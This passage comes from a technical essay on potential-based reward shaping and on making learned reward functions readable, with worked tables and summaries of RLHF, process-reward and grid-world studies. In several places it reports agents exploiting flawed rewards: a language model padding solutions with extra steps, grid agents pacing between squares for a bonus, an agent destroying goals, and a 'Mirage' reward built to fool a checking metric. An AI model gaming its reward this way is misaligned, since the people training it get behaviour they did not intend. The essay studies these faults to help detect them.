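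In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses, each labelled with one of four levels of user satisfaction inferred from the conversation. Because each response has its own label, the data constrain the offset. In the *Poolwise* test, however, the responses this model selected had an average rating of 3.24, no better than those selected by the comparison-trained models, and centring lowered that average by 0.165.

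Another approach is to learn the offset and subtract it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added a small output to the reward model that predicts the average score for a prompt from the prompt alone. They argue that in practice the offset also depends on the format of the responses seen in training. In one example, a user asks for an advertising slogan about healthy eating, and the ordinary reward model scores a technical article above an advertisement. After training with the extra output, the model ranks the advertisement first.

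A pure per-prompt offset can't explain this example, because both texts answer the same prompt and would get the same offset. The preference for articles is a real error in the reward, and the extra output corrected it by changing how the model was trained. For language models trained on the corrected rewards, scores rose from 29.5 to 31.6 on a reading comprehension benchmark but fell from 31.7 to 31.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%, but a version that also corrected for response length kept it between 85.9% and 90.5%.

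### Step scores as differences of a potential

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome models, which estimate the chance that the final answer is correct, from process models, which estimate the chance that each step is correct given what came before. A step's score can also be the change in the estimated chance of success, which is potential shaping.

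The state is now the question together with the steps written so far. The potential of a state is the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer from it. The discount factor is 1, and the finished solution has a potential of zero. The original reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. The table follows one solution that ends in a correct answer.

| | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer |
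|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Reward with shaping | | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward without shaping | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shaped rewards add up to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the per-prompt offset of 0.4, the question's potential. Removing the shaping recovers the original reward exactly, but it also removes the −0.3 that showed the solution went wrong at step 2. The row without shaping shows only that the solution ended well.

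In text, removing shaping can reduce any step scores to a single total on the last step, even if nobody designed them as changes in a potential. This is possible because a partial solution contains everything written so far, so only one route leads to it. On a grid, two routes can lead to the same square, and shaping can't change the difference between their total rewards. If each partial solution has a potential equal to minus the sum of the scores it has collected, shaping with that potential makes every score before the last zero and the last equal to the total. Two sets of step scores are therefore equivalent under shaping if their totals for complete responses differ only by a per-prompt offset. These totals should be used to compare what two models reward, but the original scores should be used to find a bad step.

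*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that score each reasoning step as a direct application of potential shaping, and says they therefore preserve the optimal policy. This is true when each step's score is the change in a potential that returns to zero at the end, but not when a process model scores the steps separately and the scores are added up. If every step scores 0.9, a correct ten-step solution earns 9 and an equally correct three-step solution earns 2.7, so the language model learns to write more steps.

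Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, derive their step scores explicitly from potential shaping. Their network estimates $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ goes wrong if all the earlier steps were correct. The chance that no error has occurred by step $t$ is then

$$S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t)).$$

With $\log S(t)$ as the potential, a discount factor of 1 and an original reward of zero on intermediate steps, the score of a step is

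$$\log S(t) - \log S(t-1) = \log(1-h(t)).$$

If the network's estimates of $h$ for three steps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the scores are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22. They add up to −1.02, the logarithm of $S(3) = 0.36$. A plot of the scores would make it easy to see that the second step is the doubtful one. No score can be positive, because another step can't raise the chance that no error has occurred.

The potential in this method doesn't return to zero at the end, so the total of −1.02 is the network's score for the whole solution, and there is no separate reward for a correct answer. Removing shaping under the usual rule for terminal states could move the −1.02 to the last step. If the last state's potential could also change, every score would become zero. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't protect against errors in the total, because a language model trained on these scores learns to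 maximise it.

Zhang and colleagues had a small language model write 128 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems and kept the one with the highest $S$ at the last step. This gave the correct answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a process model that scored steps separately and 49.2% for an outcome model. When they pooled solutions to different problems, ranking by $S$ put the correct ones nearer the top than the other methods did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to $S$ having the same meaning for every problem. That is plausible because they trained the network on whether answers were correct, which constrains the offset, and not on comparisons between solutions to the same problem.

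*SHAPE* (2026) also starts from potential shaping but uses a discount factor that depends on the length of each stretch of reasoning. If the shaping and the return use different discounting, the step scores change what the language model is trained to achieve. This change may be intended, since *SHAPE* reports better results with considerably less text.

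## What an unshaped reward still cannot tell a reader

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, so an unshaped reward correctly shows what an ideal agent would do. But real agents have to learn, and the same learning algorithm can produce very different agents from two equivalent rewards. A plot may also leave out the transitions where the reward is wrong, and a reader may not recognise a fault that the plot does show.

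### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

Suppose an agent in the three-state example chooses each move only by its immediate reward, roughly as an agent does at the very start of training. Under the original table, it has no reason to prefer any move from A, since all three earn 0. Under the shaped table, it moves from A to G for 9 and stays there, because −1 is the best reward it can get in G. Under the advantage table, it goes to B and then alternates between G and B, which is optimal. All three tables have the same canonical form, so a reader can't tell from that form which behavior to expect.

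Learning algorithms look further ahead than one step, but the effect doesn't disappear. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with more for a quicker route, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory and sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five patch of squares.

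The agents trained with PPO for three million steps, either on the task reward alone or with shaping added. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was the negative length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both started at −1. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, where 1 would mean success in every test, with the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task in brackets.

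| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

The three rewards in each row have the same unshaped form. (The equivalence is slightly inexact because about 4% of the last potential remains in the return when an episode runs out of time after 324 steps.) With lava, the shortest-path potential helped a great deal because it led agents to a gap they otherwise had trouble finding. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one.

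With a wall and the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning significantly. With the shortest-path potential, three runs never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of at least 94%. The average fell from 0.94 to 0.65, but the runs varied so much that this drop was not statistically significant.

Shaping also changed the mistakes that agents made while learning. With lava and the larger view, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase. Terminal states have a potential of zero and all other potentials are negative, so any step that ends the episode earns a bonus. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal earns about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step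 towards the goal. The shaping terms for a whole episode add up to the same discounted total whether it ends in lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best plan, but an untrained agent has not learned this yet.

A reader of the unshaped reward would see zero reward for lava and up to 1 for the goal, so they would have no reason to expect these deaths. Finding out how an agent trained on a reward network will behave requires training agents on the raw network, because agents trained on the unshaped version may behave differently.

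A reader can't always explain a failure, even from the raw numbers. In the three failed wall runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 of undiscounted reward, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. The cause of the failures remains unknown. One plausible explanation is that, with a negative potential and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent receives a small bonus at every step, even for standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned this bonus into a small penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned.

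### Readable rewards are usually slow to learn from

Because most steps earn nothing, a sparse reward is easy to read but hard to learn from. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) looked for rewards that balance ease of reading with ease of learning. They measured how informative a reward is by how well an agent could choose between actions if it looked only a few steps ahead.

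Shaping with the optimal value function gives the most informative reward by this measure, but also the one from which it is hardest to see what the expert wants. However far ahead the agent looks, the gap between the best action and any other equals the gap in their long-run value. In state A of the three-state example, going to B is better than jumping to G by 0.47 in the long run. The advantage table shows this gap in the next reward alone, as 0 against −0.47, while the original table gives both actions a next reward of 0.

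The EXPRD method lets a designer limit how many states besides the goal have rewards, then makes the reward as informative as that limit allows. The researchers tested it on a grid of four rooms with 49 states and 4 actions, where the original reward is non-zero for just one of the 196 state-action pairs. Agents learned faster with rewards in five extra states than with the original reward. When the researchers set the rewards in five chosen states by hand, agents settled on worse behaviour, and EXPRD fixed this using the same five states. In a second task, the agent had to fetch a key before going to the goal. It failed to learn under the original reward, but learned under both the dense shaped reward and a version with rewards in five extra places.

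Someone who uses EXPRD to inspect an existing reward may get a reward that differs from the original by more than shaping, because EXPRD guarantees only that the best policies under the new reward are also best under the original. It also needs the optimal policy in advance. For a learned reward, it is simpler to keep the raw network for training and the unshaped reward for reading. Devidze and colleagues also assume that sparser rewards are easier to read, and they didn't test that assumption on people.

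### A fault that unshaping exposes

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried one bonus that was *not* potential shaping. It pays the agent for getting closer to the goal but charges nothing for moving away:

$$F(s,s') = \max\big(0,\ \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big).$$

None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned to reach the goal. An agent can collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by pacing between two neighbouring squares, compared with at most 1 for the task itself.

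In a plot of the raw reward, the bonus looks like a sensible reward for progress. But write $\Delta$ for $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and suppose the discount factor is 1. Then

$$\max(0, \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}|\Delta|.$$

The first term is potential shaping with half the potential. Without it, the agent gets the same reward for moving closer as for moving away, and a reader will almost certainly notice what is wrong. If the agent can undo every move and all transitions have equal weight, the divergence-free form is exactly what remains after removing the first term.

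A search for a sparse reward might not help. Subtracting all of $\Delta$ instead of half leaves $\max(0,-\Delta)$, a bonus for moving *away* from the goal that is also equivalent to the original. All three versions have the same sum of absolute values, and the logarithmic cost is lower for either one-sided bonus than for the balanced one. So the search could return the misleading plot unchanged. This is a reason to look at a canonical form as well as the search result, even though canonical forms are usually harder to read.

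### Mirage, a fault outside the usual recordings

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to defeat methods like EPIC. In the point maze, Mirage equals the true reward except around one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. That spot is far from the start, on the other side of the wall, and off the route to the goal.

They measured the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward on three kinds of behaviour. Multiplied by 1,000, the distance was 17.0 for an agent acting at random, 0.05 for an expert and 397 for a mixture of the two. These distances correspond to correlations above 0.999 for the first two and about 0.68 for the mixture. On random behaviour, Mirage measured as closer to the true reward than the regression network, whose distance was 35.8 on the same scale. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for agents trained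 on the true reward, and agents trained on the regression network did almost as well as the latter.

Removing shaping makes no difference here. The extra reward isn't shaping, so it remains in the canonical form, but it appears on transitions that neither the expert nor the random agent is likely to make. A reader could find nothing wrong in an unshaped curve of the expert's episodes, because the reward on those steps is correct.

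Mixing expert and random behaviour within an episode shows more than plotting separate episodes of each, because the expert alone never goes near the spot and the random agent alone seldom gets that far. Gleave and colleagues switched control between the two with a probability of 5% at each step, so each kept control for about 20 steps at a time. The expert often took the agent around the wall, and the random spells then made it stray from the route.

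The mixture worked because of where this spot lay, and another mirage might be out of reach of both. Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box gives information only about the transitions it tests. This limit also applies to training an agent and watching it, although here the poor returns would have shown that something was wrong. Unlike fixed recordings, an agent in training tends to move towards whatever the reward overrates, so it makes sense to add episodes from a newly trained agent to the plot. The plot will still miss the spot if that agent never reaches it.

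### What shaping explains about the missing goal

The reward network that output 1 when no goal was visible posed a different problem, because its odd output was easy to produce but hard to interpret. In Michaud and colleagues' grid world, the environment's own rule gives a reward of 1 if the picture before the step shows a goal and the picture after it shows the agent covering that goal. The network had apparently learned to use only the second picture, and to output 1 if it contained no goal and less if it did. When the researchers filled the picture with goals, the output was strongly negative.

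In the maze with two goals, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and a slightly negative value, $-c$, for all other steps, instead of 1 and 0. In other words,

$$\text{network's output} = c \times \text{true reward} - c.$$

In endless episodes, subtracting a constant from the reward is only shaping. To the extent that the outputs took only these two values, the network's reward was equivalent to the true one by EPIC's definition, which allows rescaling. This explains why policies trained on the wrong values did almost as well. Canonicalizing and rescaling both rewards would have shown that the difference was harmless.

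The same argument applies to the picture without a goal, as long as the maze never contains one. Every step then earns 1 instead of 0. This is a constant shift, and all policies are equally good under both rewards. No episode moves between mazes with no goal, one goal and two goals, so each type can have its own offset, as separate prompts can for a language model.

But suppose, as Michaud and colleagues do, that the maze contains an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it, so an agent can move from a maze with goals to one without. An agent next to the object could touch it and then wait a step, or wait a step and then touch it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the network's discounted outputs sum to $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ for the first route and $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$ for the second. The true reward is 0 for both. The two routes form a diamond, and shaping can't change the difference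 between them, so the network's error is real, and an agent trained on its outputs would destroy the goals.

Removing shaping from each maze separately could therefore hide the warning. In the maze without a goal, the constant output of 1 is pure shaping, so an unshaped plot could show 0 everywhere, the correct reward for that maze. The hand-made picture that revealed the network's rule would then look normal. It is safer to try hand-made inputs on the raw network first, and include transitions between situations when removing shaping afterwards.

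The results for the two Atari games also show that readers can learn little about training from how a reward curve looks. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the curve stayed clean for Breakout but became noisy for Seaquest. They then trained policies on each network and, for comparison, on the game's true reward. The last column gives the second return as a share of the first.

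| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on reward network | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

With the score removed, the network with the noisy curve came closer to the true reward's result than the network with the clean one. The exact shares may not mean much, since returns in Atari games can vary a lot between runs, but a reader judging by the curves would have expected the network with the clean curve to come closer.

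### How shaping enters a saliency map

To make their saliency maps for the grid world, Michaud and colleagues calculated how much the reward would change if each pixel changed slightly. In other words, they took the gradient of the reward with respect to both pictures. Shaping adds the gradient of the potential to each half of the map:

$$\frac{\partial R'}{\partial s'} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'} + \gamma\,\nabla\Phi(s'), \qquad \frac{\partial R'}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial s} - \nabla\Phi(s).$$

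Any input that affects the potential appears twice in the shaped reward, once before the step and once after it, with opposite signs and nearly the same strength. Suppose a point on a line gets a reward of 1 near the origin and 0 elsewhere, and the potential is the negative distance from the origin. At position 3, a small change in position doesn't affect the true reward. The shaped reward, however, has a gradient of 1 for the old position and, with a discount factor of 0.99, −0.99 for the new one. A saliency map would mark the position as important at every step, purely because of the shaping.

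Michaud and colleagues plotted only the size of the gradient, which hides the opposite signs. Their map for the single-goal network was strong in the second picture and weak in the first, so it lacked the double pattern. This doesn't rule out shaping, because a saliency map shows which inputs a network uses, and a network can sometimes calculate a shaping term from only one of the two states. In the two-goal maze, the network calculated its constant shift from the goals visible in the second picture alone, which was possible because goals don't move between the two pictures.

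If the potential is a neural network, one can subtract its gradient to get a map of the unshaped reward. For a sparse reward, that map may be almost blank. In the example of the point on a line, it would be zero everywhere except at the edges of the rewarded region. Readers would probably learn more from blurring whole regions of the image, as Michaud and colleagues did for the Atari games, or from making inputs by hand.

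### Evidence on human readers

The main argument for removing shaping is that it makes faults easier for people to find. Jenner and Gleave judged their own plots, and the papers on EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD evaluate distances between reward functions. None of this work compared how many faults people find with and without shaping.

The closest evidence from people concerns short, hand-written rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The agent has to stay fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function consisted of four numbers. Participants also had video clips of 12 recorded episodes and a ranking of those episodes that stood for an expert's preferences.

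With only this information, participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. Each reward was just four numbers, with little clutter to remove, so the difficulty must have been working out what an agent would do with them. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". In 11 of the 12 pairs, the second number was positive in the worse reward and zero or negative in the better one. That number is apparently the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can collect by staying near the water and never eating.

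The participants did much better with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares the expert's ranking of episodes with the ranking by return under a reward function, and runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If a reward function ranks four driving outcomes and agrees with a person on five of the six pairs, the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their average mental workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score and to 1.83 with the score and chart together.

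Potential shaping doesn't change the score when episodes never end and all start from the same distribution of states, so one can calculate the score from a raw reward network. In this study, episodes stopped after 200 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so about 13% of the final potential would have remained in the return, and strong shaping could have changed some rankings. Muslimani and colleagues didn't compare shaped rewards with unshaped ones, but their result suggests that a reader of an unshaped plot would also benefit from seeing which episodes the reward ranks highest.

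*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) tested explanations of a reward network on a second neural network instead of a human reader. AIRL had learned the reward in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. Each explanation showed two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. The second network was trained on 800 of these pairs and then predicted the rewards of new ones. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues think one reason is that the reward was noisy, with different values for situations that looked alike.

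Shaping may have added to the difficulty. If both stretches have $n$ steps and the discount factor is close to 1, shaping changes the difference between their average rewards by

$$\frac{\Phi(\text{end of first}) - \Phi(\text{end of second})}{n}.$$

Their best method produced stretches of fewer than three steps on average, so this term can be large. The method also favoured pairs with very different rewards. With a heavily shaped reward, it would tend to pick pairs that end in states with very different potentials, and a reader would learn mostly about the potential. Repeating the test with the shaping removed would take little work. A better score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because, as Wehner and colleagues note, a neural network can use many more features at once than a person can.

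### An experiment with readers

To settle the question, researchers would need to know the faults in advance. They could plant different kinds of fault in simple rewards, such as too much reward at one spot, as in Mirage, a bonus without a matching penalty, or a reward that depends on whether a goal is visible. They should leave some rewards without faults, because otherwise readers who see problems everywhere would score well. They would then add shaping from several potentials, including irregular ones and ones that rise towards the goal, as people's feedback might produce.

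Each participant would see some rewards raw, some in a canonical form and some after a search for a sparse equivalent, but never the same reward twice. The order should vary between participants, so that practice doesn't favour one kind of plot. Participants would say whether the reward has a fault, where it is, and what an agent trained on it would do. The researchers could check that prediction by training agents on the raw reward. They should also record time, workload and confidence. The study should include some learned reward networks, where leftover noise may cancel out any benefit.

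The study would have to be larger than the one with 11 practitioners. If readers find 65% of faults in raw plots and 80% in unshaped ones, about 140 independent judgments of faulty rewards for each kind of plot would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Muslimani and colleagues collected 44 judgments per condition, which was enough because the score made a large difference. Several judgments from one person aren't fully independent, so a few dozen participants would be a reasonable minimum.

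Some of the planted faults should lie outside the plotted transitions. Readers can't find these faults from the plot, but they may trust a tidy plot more than a messy one. If removing shaping helped people find visible faults but also made them more confident in rewards with hidden ones, it might not help them decide which rewards to trust.

### Showing the removed potential

The potential contains much of what an unshaped plot leaves out, and the two are easy to show side by side. On a grid, the potential needs only one number per square. In larger environments, a second curve can show it over time. A reader can rebuild the raw reward exactly from the unshaped reward and the potential, apart from any error in the discount factor.

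For the shaped three-state table, the first plot would show a reward of 1 for moving from B to G, and the second would show potentials of 0, 5 and 10 for A, B and G. A reader could see what an agent is rewarded for in the long run and which states the shaping steers it toward early in training. The potentials also depend on which standard form is used. Converting the shaped table to the EPIC form removes potentials of −1, 3.67 and 9 instead. The differences between states are nearly the same, so where the potential rises and falls is informative, but its exact values matter little.

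The potential can also reveal a failed search. If the unshaped curve is flat and the potential closely follows the expert's expected return, the search may have moved the whole reward into the potential. For preference-trained rewards, the potential may show what the judges regarded as progress, which is worth knowing even though the potential doesn't affect the best policy.

A second plot may also confuse people, because high potential looks like high reward even though an agent can't earn anything by staying where the potential is high. An experiment with readers should therefore include the two plots together as a separate condition.

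In the grid with a wall or lava, a map of the straight-line potential would rise towards the goal straight through the obstacle, and a reader could guess that agents would get stuck there. A map of the shortest-path potential would lead through the gap, and no reader would have predicted from it that, with a wall and the smaller view, three out of ten agents would never learn to reach the goal.
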